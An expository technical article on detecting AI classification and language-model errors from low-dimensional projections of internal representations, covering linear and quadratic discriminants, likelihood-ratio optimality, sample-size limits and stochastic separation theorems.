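# Detecting AI errors from low-dimensional projections of a model's internal representations: linear and nonlinear maps

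## What is projected, and what counts as an error?

A neural network that classifies images or answers questions computes many numbers between its input and its output. These numbers, collected into a list, are the network's internal representation of that input. For about a decade, researchers have asked whether this representation can be used to detect wrong outputs. They look for a simple formula that turns the representation into a number that tends to be higher when the model is wrong than when it is right. Such a formula would add only a little arithmetic to what the model already computes, whereas retraining a large model to remove its mistakes takes far more computation and can introduce new mistakes.

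Several research communities work on this problem, mostly separately. The mathematicians Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin, with colleagues, develop "AI error correctors", small add-ons to a trained model that accept or reject its decisions. Language model researchers fit very similar formulas, which they call probes. A related field tries to recognise images unlike any in a classifier's training data. These communities use different terms, and they don't all mean the same thing by "error".

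### The classifier, the representation and the threshold

An image classifier F receives a picture u and outputs one label, such as "cat", from a fixed list. One of its hidden layers produces d numbers, the representation z = Φ(u), where Φ is the map from the picture to those numbers. This notation comes from *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's test, a network sorted photographs of broken pottery into five vessel forms, and z was the 512-number output of the second-to-last layer.

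A projection map h turns z into a single number, a score. Here, a high score means that the label is suspect. The designer picks a threshold τ, and the corrector rejects the label "cat" if h(z) is above τ and accepts it otherwise. (Tyukin and colleagues give suspicious cases low scores, which is equivalent to changing the sign of h.) A rejection can serve as an abstention, after which a human expert or another model handles the picture. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes an older design that also includes a new decision rule to replace the rejected output. The corrector in that design may use any input, internal or output signal of the system. Neither design alters F.

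The corrector can reject a correct "cat" label or accept "cat" for a picture of a dog. Tyukin and colleagues therefore track two probabilities, that the corrector accepts "cat" when the label is right and that it rejects "cat" when the label is wrong. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these errors. If 50 of 1,000 "cat" labels are wrong, a corrector that accepts every label is right 95% of the time but catches no mistakes. Raising the threshold τ makes the corrector accept more correct labels, but also more wrong ones. Tyukin and colleagues fit a separate map and threshold for each label and prove lower bounds on both probabilities.

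### Linear and nonlinear maps

In linear algebra a projection is a linear map that changes nothing when applied a second time. The familiar case is the orthogonal projection, which drops a point straight down onto a line or plane. The literature on error detection uses the word more loosely. Tyukin and colleagues allow h to be any measurable function from the d numbers to one number, a condition so weak that practically every formula meets it, and they point out that earlier work on correctors considered only linear maps. (Their pottery test used linear maps all the same.)

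Suppose that the representation has only three numbers, z = (z₁, z₂, z₃), and that correct "cat" pictures have the average representation (1, 0, 1). Here are one linear and one nonlinear map:

- linear: h(z) = z₁ − 2z₂ + 2z₃
- nonlinear: h(z) = (z₁ − 1)² + z₂² + (z₃ − 1)², the squared distance from the average cat

| Picture labelled "cat" | z | Linear score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
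| Average cat | (1, 0, 1) | 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Picture A | (2, −1, 0.5) | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25 |
| Picture B | (0, 1, 1.5) | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25 |

Pictures A and B lie equally far from the average cat, on opposite sides. With a threshold of 4, the linear map rejects A and accepts B. No threshold on this map can reject both and keep the average cat, because the average cat's score falls between theirs. The squared distance, with a threshold of 2, rejects both. This helps if wrong labels occur on both sides, but if they occur only on A's side, the distance map needlessly rejects B, a correctly labeled picture of an unusual cat.

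### Fitting a map and scoring it

The usual measure of a map's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random wrong case scores higher than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the map tends to score correct cases higher than wrong ones. If two wrong cases score 5 and 2 and two correct ones score 3 and 1, the wrong case scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so the designer still has to choose one even when the AUROC is high.

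Principal component analysis (PCA) can reduce the number of dimensions in a representation before fitting a map. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on, and keeps the first few. It does not use labels. Tyukin and colleagues used PCA to reduce their 512 numbers to 14, retaining 99.87% of the variance. They then fitted a Fisher discriminant, a linear map built from class averages, for each vessel form.

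Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and passes it through an S-shaped curve to give a probability of error. Because the curve always rises, it preserves the ranking of cases, so the method counts as a linear projection. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises, which keeps the weights small when there are many coordinates and few labelled examples. Many papers report the penalty as C, which the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn (*sklearn.linear model.LogisticRegression*) defines as the inverse of the penalty's strength. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) strengthened the penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.001 on three instruction-tuned language models, and the average AUROC rose from 0.935 to 0.957.

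The most common nonlinear probe is a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It computes many weighted sums of the representation's values, applies a nonlinear function to each sum (typically setting negative values to zero), and combines the results in further weighted sums. Lee and colleagues use one layer of 256 of these transformed sums, called units. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, uses 128 units and compares the MLP with logistic regression and with a simpler linear map, the direction from one class average to the other. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, logistic regression has about 4,100 weights to fit, and a 256-unit MLP has more than a million.

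### Three targets under one name

An "error" detector may be designed to detect any of three things. The first is a wrong decision by the model itself, such as outputting "cat" for a picture of a dog. The second is a false statement in the model's input. The third is an input unlike the training data, which the literature calls out-of-distribution.

A wrong decision, a false statement in the input, and an input unlike the training data can each occur without the others. A classifier may label a sharp photograph of a common dog breed "cat", even though the training set contains many similar photographs and the input contains no statement. A model that takes both text and images may receive an ordinary cat photograph with the false caption "this is a dog" and still correctly answer "cat". A classifier trained only on photographs may correctly label a pencil drawing of a cat, although nothing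 in its training data resembled the drawing.

The confusion between wrong decisions and unfamiliar inputs is an old problem in image research. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated them as related problems and proposed one score for both: the largest probability in the classifier's output, which tends to be lower in either case. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, complain that much later work claims to catch a classifier's failures but tests only whether a score picks out unfamiliar images. Such a test rewards a score for accepting a familiar image even when the classifier gets it wrong. When they compared scores from several fields on actual failures, under many kinds of change in the data, the largest-probability score did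 best overall. They also warn about comparing methods that alter the classifier, because a method that makes the classifier worse may raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to spot. Correctors avoid this problem because they leave the classifier, and hence its set of mistakes, unchanged.

The representation of an unfamiliar image can also resemble that of a familiar one. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs has no correct label for an airplane, but it may confidently label it a cat or a dog if the airplane shares the features that separate the two animals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and also tests a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks by showing it dogs, which it could only mislabel. The representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats because the training task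 had not required the network to separate them. A distance-based score distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance.

A model can get better at detecting unfamiliar inputs while getting worse at detecting its own mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of the same network trained on small photographs in 100 classes, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix copy was better at telling handwritten digits from the photographs, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own mistakes. Li, Sha and colleagues propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, and accepting a label only if the picture looks familiar enough and the label seems trustworthy enough. A "true accept" is a familiar picture with a correct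 label that clears both thresholds, and a "false accept" is anything else that clears both. Every familiar picture that isn't a true accept counts as a "false reject", so a misclassified familiar picture that clears both thresholds is counted as both a false accept and a false reject. Adding the second score helped a good deal when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

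In language models, false statements need to be distinguished from other detection targets. For *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted a wrong intermediate result, such as a value one too high or ten times too large, in the text that the model had to continue from. A logistic-regression probe recognised the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models. The same probe could not distinguish problems in which the planted error spoiled the final answer from those in which the model recovered, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. However, they had fitted the probe to recognise planted errors, so a map fitted to the final failures might do better. No model solved even a third of the clean problems, which also leaves few cases where a right answer could turn into a wrong one. Even so, the results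 show that near-perfect detection of a falsehood in the input is not evidence that a probe can predict one in the output.

### Supplied answers and the model's own

Tests on language models fall into two groups, depending on the source of the text. In a supplied-answer test, the model reads true and false answers written by others, and the detector has to tell them apart. In an own-answer test, the detector assesses answers or actions that the model itself produced, as a working error corrector would have to.

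Supplied answers are convenient because the researcher knows in advance which are false and can pair a true and a false answer to the same question, so that the question's difficulty does not indicate whether an answer is true. But the false answers may be sentences that the model would never write. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from a widely used collection of supplied answers, "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

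Scores on the two kinds of test can differ greatly. Lee and colleagues ran most of their study on supplied answers, where their probe reached an AUROC of 0.943. They also ran a pilot with 817 examples on answers that the model had generated. There, the direction between the average representations of true and false supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477. They tested only whether that direction carries over unchanged, on one model and one set of questions, so a map fitted to the model's own answers might still succeed.

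Servedio and colleagues trained probes on models' own answers. They asked a model each trivia question ten times, had another language model mark every answer against the reference, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. An MLP with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, trained and tested on these answers, averaged 0.55 to 0.59 accuracy, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The same kind of probe had reached about 0.83 on supplied statements for the better of the two models. Selecting questions this way makes the test hard, arguably harder than ordinary use, because a probe can't improve its accuracy by recognising which questions are difficult. Both models were also small and already old.

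Own-answer tests also require deciding which answers were wrong, and a crude rule for this can create a signal unrelated to correctness. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines models that write conclusions from given premises. A rule that counts matching keywords marked 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while two strong language models acting as judges under a strict standard accepted 5.5%. The keyword label depends partly on an answer's length and wording, which the representation also reflects, so a probe can predict the label without any information about whether the conclusion follows. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted the keyword label about as well as the probes did. Under the judges' strict labels, for a model with four billion parameters, those features reached an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for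 the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader could see from the text.

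## Why can one number be enough to reveal an error?

A representation may hold thousands of numbers, but a corrector only has to accept or reject a decision. That choice depends on a single number, the probability that the decision is wrong. This probability, η(z), is the share of wrong decisions among all cases with the representation z. The function η is a projection map, and no other map makes a better detector.

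### The probability of error

Suppose that z can take only four values, A to D, and that a classifier makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

| z | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions | Error probability η | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 36 |
| B | 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 6 |
| C | 180 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| D | 665 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.14 |

A corrector that rejects A and B catches 70 of the 100 errors and raises 55 false alarms, which are rejections of correct decisions. To catch more errors with the same 55 false alarms, another rule would have to accept some cases in A or B and reject some in C or D instead. Rejecting cases in B catches 30/45, or about 0.67, errors per false alarm, while rejecting cases in C catches only 20/180, or about 0.11, so any such exchange would catch fewer errors.

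Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933. Let p₁(z) be the density of z among wrong decisions (how common that representation is there) and p₀(z) its density among correct ones. The likelihood ratio is p₁(z)/p₀(z). For A it is 40/100 divided by 10/900, which is 36. Among all rules with the same rate of false alarms, the one that rejects when this ratio exceeds a threshold misses the fewest errors. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply this lemma to a classifier's correct and wrong decisions. Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the error probability:

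η(z) / (1 − η(z)) = π / (1 − π) × p₁(z) / p₀(z)

Here π is the classifier's overall error rate. The left side rises whenever the ratio rises, so sorting cases by either one gives the same order, and any threshold on one matches some threshold on the other. Medical statisticians use the same fact to combine several blood markers into one diagnostic score. Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn (2026) point out in *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* that the likelihood ratio detects the most disease at every false-alarm rate, and so has the highest possible AUROC.

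*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that a threshold on the expected loss from accepting a decision is optimal for three different goals. A designer may assign a loss to each rejection and minimise the total expected loss, accept as many decisions as possible while keeping the error rate among them at or below a target, or accept a required share of decisions with as few errors as possible. Cases exactly at the threshold may need to be decided by a coin toss. The result holds for any fixed classifier, however inaccurate. When all errors are equally bad, the expected loss is the error probability. In the table, a designer would reject exactly A and B if told to treat a rejection as a quarter as bad as an error, to keep the error rate among accepted decisions at or below 30/875, or to accept at least 875 decisions.

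The corrector can also replace η with any number that sorts cases in the same order as the expected loss, which Franc and colleagues call a "proper uncertainty score". With a single threshold, the number only has to put each case on the correct side of it. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), rejecting a case counts as 0.2 of an error, so the label is acceptable once its probability exceeds 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

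One candidate for this number is the classifier's confidence, the largest probability in its output, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline. Heng and Soh prove that no projection map could improve on confidence if it equalled the true chance of a correct label for every picture. Trained networks rarely meet this condition, which is stricter than the usual requirement that confidence match accuracy on average. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and outputs 0.9 for every picture meets the usual requirement, but its confidence is the same whether the label is right or wrong. A corrector is useful to the extent that the representation contains information about errors that the classifier's confidence does not reflect.

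One number is therefore enough in principle, but η may be a very complicated function of z. The distribution of correct and wrong cases determines whether a weighted sum can replace η.

### The best map for Gaussian classes

The shape of the best map is easy to derive if both groups follow Gaussian (normal) distributions. Let correct cases have mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀, and wrong cases mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁. A covariance matrix is a d-by-d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and, elsewhere, numbers that describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. For a Gaussian class, the density at z depends on the squared Mahalanobis distance,

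D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

which measures how far z lies from the class mean relative to the spread of the class in that direction. The density is proportional to |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−D²(z)/2), where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood ratio preserves the order of cases and turns the quotient into a difference:

log p₁(z)/p₀(z) = ½ D₀²(z) − ½ D₁²(z) + ½ log(|Σ₀|/|Σ₁|)

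The best score is thus high when z lies far from the correct cases and close to the wrong ones. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, work through the remaining algebra. Each squared distance expands into three terms:

D²(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μᵀΣ⁻¹z + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

Only the first of these terms is quadratic in z. If the two classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, that term is identical in both distances and cancels. What remains is a weighted sum plus a constant:

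h(z) = wᵀz + constant, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is the Fisher discriminant. For Gaussian classes with equal covariances it is exactly the best map, and no nonlinear map can beat it.

The factor Σ⁻¹ can change the weights substantially. Suppose that z has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them, and that errors shift the mean of the first coordinate by 1 and leave the second unchanged. The weights are then 2.78 and −2.22. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but it shares most of its random variation with the first, so subtracting it removes noise. The AUROC rises from 0.76 with the first coordinate alone to 0.88 with both.

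If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the best map also contains

½ zᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)z

Narsky gives the full formula in *StatPatternRecognition*, a software package for separating signal from background in particle physics. The extra term involves squares of coordinates and products of pairs of coordinates, so the boundary between accepted and rejected cases is a curved surface, for example an ellipsoid around the more compact class. Logistic regression cannot reproduce this term unless the designer adds the squares and products as inputs.

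The linear form is optimal whenever the log-ratio is a weighted sum of the coordinates, even if the data aren't Gaussian. Logistic regression also assumes that the log-ratio is such a sum. Two Gaussians are not always a good description of the data. For example, the pictures that a classifier wrongly labels "cat" might include dogs, foxes and fur hats, which could form three separate clusters, and then neither formula is exactly right.

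### Two examples

**(a) A difference in means.** Let both classes have variance 1 in every direction, with no correlations, and let their means lie 1.4 apart. This is a pure mean shift, the kind of difference that Lee and colleagues report in language models. The Fisher discriminant measures the position of z along the line through the two means. Along that line, correct cases have mean 0 and errors have mean 1.4, both with variance 1. The gap between a random error and a random correct case has mean 1.4 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

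AUROC = Φ(1.4/√2) = Φ(0.99) ≈ 0.84

where Φ is the normal distribution function, not the map from picture to representation. The number of dimensions doesn't enter, and no map of any form can exceed 0.84 here.

Such a detector still makes many mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. A threshold halfway between the means catches 38 of the 50 errors but also rejects 230 correct decisions. Rejecting only decisions that are more likely wrong than right requires moving the threshold to 2.8, where the detector catches about four errors and rejects about two correct decisions. The overall error rate affects where the threshold should be, but not the direction of the projection.

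**(b) A difference in spread.** Let z have 50 independent normal coordinates, each with mean 0 in both classes and with variance 1 for correct cases and 1.5 for errors. Any weighted sum of the coordinates is then normally distributed around 0 in both classes. A random error is as likely to score below a random correct case as above it, so every linear projection has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Narsky calls the linear discriminant "useless" in this situation, which is almost literally true. If the weighted sum has variance 1 among correct cases, a threshold of 2 catches 5.1% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. But thresholds below 0 flag a smaller share of errors than of correct cases, which cancels the advantage of thresholds above 0 when the AUROC is computed.

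The log-ratio reduces to |z|²/6 minus a constant, where |z|² is the squared length (the sum of the squared coordinates). The squared length averages 50 among correct cases, with a standard deviation of 10, and 75 among errors, with a standard deviation of 15. The squared length therefore has an AUROC of about 0.92. A single squared coordinate would reach only 0.56, so almost all of the signal comes from adding up 50 small differences in spread.

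Many real problems probably combine both kinds of difference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data*, use a formula by Su and Liu for the best that a linear map can do when Gaussian classes differ in spread. The weights are proportional to (Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and the AUROC is

Φ(√((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)))

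When the means are equal, this gives Φ(0) = 0.5, as in example (b). Tyukin and colleagues used the same sum of two covariance matrices, apart from the sign, to compute their pottery correctors. The table compares the two examples with a mixture of both, all in 50 dimensions.

| Means | Variance, correct and wrong | Best linear map | Best map of any form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 apart | 1 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
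| Equal | 1 and 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1.4 apart | 1 and 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The mixed case is the most misleading in practice, because a linear detector with an AUROC of 0.81 seems good, and you can't tell from its score that a nonlinear map could reach 0.95.

### What no map can recover

The only input to a projection map is the representation z. If a correct and a wrong decision have the same z, every map gives them the same score, regardless of its formula or how much data it was fitted to. If z has the same distribution for wrong decisions as for correct ones, then η(z) equals the overall error rate everywhere and every map has an AUROC of 0.5.

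Suppose the people who labelled a training set marked every lynx as a cat. Training then pushes the representations of lynxes and cats together. If they coincide at some layer, no detector that reads that layer can distinguish a lynx wrongly labelled "cat" from a real cat. In the test by Li, Lu and colleagues, the representations of dogs and cats overlapped and came close to coinciding.

When the two densities partly overlap, the share of errors that a rule catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most half the total difference between them, ½∫|p₁(z) − p₀(z)|dz. In example (a) this limit is 52 percentage points, and the halfway threshold reaches it by catching 76% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 24%.

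The ceiling depends on the representation. An earlier layer, or the input itself, may contain information that the last layers have discarded, and adding that information to z can raise the ceiling. Removing coordinates can only lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged. Principal component analysis can lower it because a low-variance direction that it drops could hold most of the difference between correct and wrong cases.

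A poor score from one map doesn't mean that the information is missing. In example (b), every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, so a researcher who tried only linear probes might wrongly conclude that the representation contained no information about the errors.

### Fitting the map with few labelled errors

In practice nobody knows p₀, p₁ or η, so the designer has to estimate the map from examples, and a good classifier produces few errors to learn from. To fit correctors for the five vessel forms in their pottery test, Tyukin and colleagues had 1,562, 288, 64, 53 and 45 errors.

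Having few labelled errors makes even a linear map less accurate. In example (a), the designer might have enough correct cases to know their mean and covariance exactly, but only n labelled errors. The average of those n error vectors differs from the true error mean by a random amount with variance 1/n in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them over d coordinates is about d/n. This tilts the fitted direction away from the best one and lowers the AUROC to roughly Φ(1.96/√(2(1.96 + d/n))), where 1.96 is the square of 1.4.

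| Coordinates d | Labelled errors n | AUROC of the fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.79 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 50 | 0.56 |

The best possible AUROC is 0.84 in all four rows. The rows with 4,096 coordinates probably exaggerate the loss for real models, whose representations vary mostly in far fewer directions. They still show why reducing the number of dimensions or penalising large weights can help, as Lee and colleagues found when they strengthened the penalty on their logistic regression.

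A full quadratic map needs much more data than a linear one because it requires a separate covariance matrix for the errors. This matrix has 1,275 distinct entries for 50 coordinates and 131,328 for 512. With 100 labelled errors in example (a), the fitted linear map would have an AUROC of about 0.81, while the fitted quadratic map's would be below 0.6. The quadratic formula is still correct here because it includes the linear one as a special case. Its extra terms should be zero, but their estimates are so noisy that they obscure the signal.

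The quadratic map performs even worse in example (b), where a linear map is useless. The inverse of a covariance matrix estimated from 100 vectors in 50 dimensions is, on average, about twice as large as it should be. The fitted formula therefore treats the errors as more tightly packed than the correct cases, although they are actually more spread out. It gives long vectors low scores, and its AUROC drops below 0.5. The squared length needs labelled errors only to set the threshold, and its AUROC stays at 0.92. A map is harder to fit when the designer must estimate more quantities, so a nonlinear map with few of them can be easier to fit than a linear map with many.

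Heng and Soh observed a similar collapse on real images. Their quadratic score compares the Mahalanobis distance from z to the correctly classified training images with the distance to the misclassified ones. They added it to the logit margin, which is the gap between the classifier's two largest raw outputs and requires no fitting. They evaluated each score by the error rate among accepted decisions, averaged over all possible shares of accepted decisions, so lower is better. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, this average was 4.83% for the margin alone. Adding the quadratic score lowered it to 4.13% with all the labelled training images and to 4.19% with a tenth of them, but raised it to 10.5% with 1% of them. That 1% contained only about ten images per class, of which perhaps two were errors, since the classifier was right about 80% of the time. Another nonlinear score,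 based on distances to the nearest correct and wrong examples, has no covariance matrix to estimate and still helped at 1%, lowering the average to 4.58% when combined with the margin.

Simulations by Sewak and colleagues show both sides of this trade-off. In simulated data on four blood markers, with samples of 50 to 200 people, methods that assumed equal correlations lost accuracy when the correlations between markers differed between the sick and the healthy. In a further test with 200 people, they added more and more noise variables. The simplest version of their model, which allowed only for shifts in location, held up best, and the versions with separate correlations for each group deteriorated faster. Narsky likewise writes that the quadratic term often improves the separation but can make it worse when the classes aren't Gaussian or there are too few data to estimate their covariances.

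How the designer fits a linear map matters too. Logistic regression estimates the weights directly, while the Fisher discriminant computes them from the class means and covariances. Sewak and colleagues cite a result that logistic regression is only about two-thirds as efficient as the Fisher discriminant when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, so it needs about one and a half times as many examples for the same precision. But logistic regression relies on weaker assumptions and may do better when the data are far from Gaussian.

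For the pottery correctors, a covariance matrix of all 512 coordinates estimated from 45 errors would have no inverse. Cutting the representation to 14 coordinates left only 105 distinct entries to estimate in each matrix. Tyukin and colleagues chose the Fisher discriminant because it is numerically and statistically stable when the covariance matrices are well behaved. Alternatives such as support vector machines find a separating plane by iterative optimisation. The Fisher discriminant also takes less computation. Gorban and colleagues note that the computation needed for the covariances grows in proportion to the number of examples, whereas that needed to train a support vector machine grows with at least the square of that number. They also prefer linear maps because, in data of truly high dimension, even this simple discriminant can separate errors from very large numbers of correct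 decisions.

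## Why do linear projections work so well in high dimensions?

When a cloud of points spreads in a hundred independent directions, a single hyperplane (the higher-dimensional counterpart of a flat sheet) can separate almost any chosen point from all the others. A hyperplane can cut off a point only if it lies on the outside of the cloud, and almost every point in such a cloud does, whereas in three dimensions most points lie inside. For an error corrector, the chosen point represents a known error, and the others represent known correct decisions. Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues have proved a series of these results, which they call stochastic separation theorems.

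Data fill a high-dimensional space only sparsely, which leaves plenty of room around each point and makes points easy to isolate. Mathematicians call such helpful effects the "blessing of dimensionality". High dimension is better known for the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase Richard Bellman coined in the 1950s for problems that get exponentially harder as dimensions are added. For example, training data must grow exponentially with the dimension to fill the space equally densely (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

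### Fisher separability

The theorems apply to representations after three standard preprocessing steps. The designer subtracts the mean, drops the directions with very little variance, and rescales the rest so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This last step, called whitening, turns the covariance matrix into the identity matrix, so the factor Σ⁻¹ disappears from the Fisher discriminant. If there is only one known error x, the mean of the error class is x, so the discriminant's weights are the coordinates of x and require no training.

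The score of another case y is then the inner product (x, y), which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The error's own score is (x, x), its squared length. The error x is Fisher-separable from a set Y of correct cases, with a threshold α between 0 and 1, if

(x, y) ≤ α(x, x) for every y in Y.

With α = 0.8, every correct case must score at most 80% of what the error scores, and the corrector rejects anything above that limit. In two dimensions, let the error be x = (0.9, 0). Its score is 0.81, so the limit is 0.648. The correct case (0.5, 0.8) scores 0.45, so the corrector accepts it. The correct case (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72, which is above the limit, so x is not Fisher-separable from it at this threshold.

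Fisher separability is a stricter requirement than linear separability, which only requires a separating hyperplane at any angle. The difference is obvious in low dimensions. In high dimensions, according to *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021), Fisher separability becomes "a generic phenomenon", so the simple formula is usually enough.

### The proof

The basic proof, by Gorban and colleagues, uses only the volume of a ball. It assumes that all the representations lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and that the error x is a random point, equally likely to fall anywhere in the ball.

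1. **One correct case excludes a ball.** The separation from y fails if (x, y) > α(x, x). Dividing by α and completing the square turns this into |x − y/(2α)|² < |y|²/(4α²). The separation therefore fails exactly when x lies inside a ball with centre y/(2α) and radius |y|/(2α).
2. **The excluded ball is small.** Since |y| is at most 1, the radius is at most 1/(2α), which is 0.625 for α = 0.8. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the excluded ball has at most (2α)⁻ᵈ times the volume of the unit ball. That is 39% in two dimensions and about 4 × 10⁻²¹ in 100 dimensions.
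3. **The volumes add up.** All the correct cases together exclude at most |Y|(2α)⁻ᵈ of the unit ball, where |Y| is the number of cases. The chance that x falls in the excluded region is no greater than this share. It stays below a chosen failure rate θ if |Y| < θ(2α)ᵈ.

For α = 0.8 and θ = 0.01, the limit in 100 dimensions is 0.01 × 1.6¹⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ correct cases. In 10 dimensions it is 0.01 × 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 1.1, so the theorem covers only one correct case. The limit is far lower for the stronger property that every point in a random sample is separable from every other, because a sample of M points contains about M² ordered pairs that could fail.

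| Dimensions d | Correct cases that one random error can be separated from | Random points that can all be separated from each other |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 120 | 15 |
| 30 | 13,000 | 163 |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 17,900 |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁹ |

(Both columns use α = 0.8 and a 99% probability of success, with points spread evenly through a ball.)

These numbers arise because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A random correct case therefore has almost no component along the direction of the error. The error vector is almost certainly long, since all but 0.003% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies in the outer tenth of its radius.

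The proof assumes that the error is random, but it assumes nothing about the correct cases except that they lie in the ball. They can form clusters, depend on one another or come from a source that changes over time. This helps correctors, because real streams of data are rarely independent samples from one fixed distribution. However, the argument depends on errors being random, and real errors may not be. A fox that a classifier labels "cat" probably has a representation close to those of real cats, where a random point in the ball would almost never land.

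### Which clouds are spread out enough?

Earlier results covered only particular distributions. In 1988 Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed that exponentially many random points in a ball can all be extreme points, meaning that none lies inside the shape that the others span. In 2009 David Donoho and Jared Tanner proved that a random point from a Gaussian cloud is, with high probability, linearly separable from a large random set. They counted this as the main one of three "surprises" of high dimension. Numerical experiments suggested that other distributions share this separability, but Donoho and Tanner left open which ones. In 2016 Gorban and colleagues added a fourth surprise, that the separating hyperplane can be the simple Fisher discriminant.

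Gorban and Tyukin (2017) proved this in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* for points spread evenly through a ball and for points in a cube with independent coordinates. By their estimate, 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball are all separable from each other with a probability above 99%. In their simulations of 20,000 points in cubes of up to 5,000 dimensions, separation succeeded much more often than their formulas guaranteed. In d dimensions, a second hyperplane can usually separate up to about d points that the first one leaves on the wrong side. With two hyperplanes, one point in 100 dimensions is separable from 7 × 10¹⁶ others, with a chance of failure below five in a billion.

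Later theorems replaced these particular shapes with two general conditions. The distribution must not have heavy tails, and it must not have clumps, which are regions of tiny volume that hold a large share of the probability.

The simplest version caps the error's density. The excluded-ball proof still works if that density is at most C/rᵈ times that of an even spread, where C is a constant and r lies between 1/(2α) and 1. The limit on the number of correct cases then falls to θ(2rα)ᵈ/C. With r = 0.75, C = 1 and d = 100, the density may be up to 3.1 trillion times that of an even spread. This is a modest concentration, because points spread evenly through a slightly smaller ball, of radius 0.75, already reach it. A random error is then still separable from 828,180 correct cases, down from 2.6 × 10¹⁸ for an even spread.

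Gorban and colleagues answered Donoho and Tanner's question with a condition they call "smeared absolute continuity", or SmAC. Ordinary absolute continuity means that a region of zero volume has zero probability. SmAC requires, roughly, that a convex region of exponentially small volume also have exponentially small probability, even when the positions of all the other points are known. Under this condition, exponentially many points are linearly separable, though not always by the Fisher discriminant. The theorem is very general, but it covers at most 1.05ᵈ points. In 100 dimensions that is only 131 points, and any 101 points are linearly separable anyway unless they all lie on one hyperplane.

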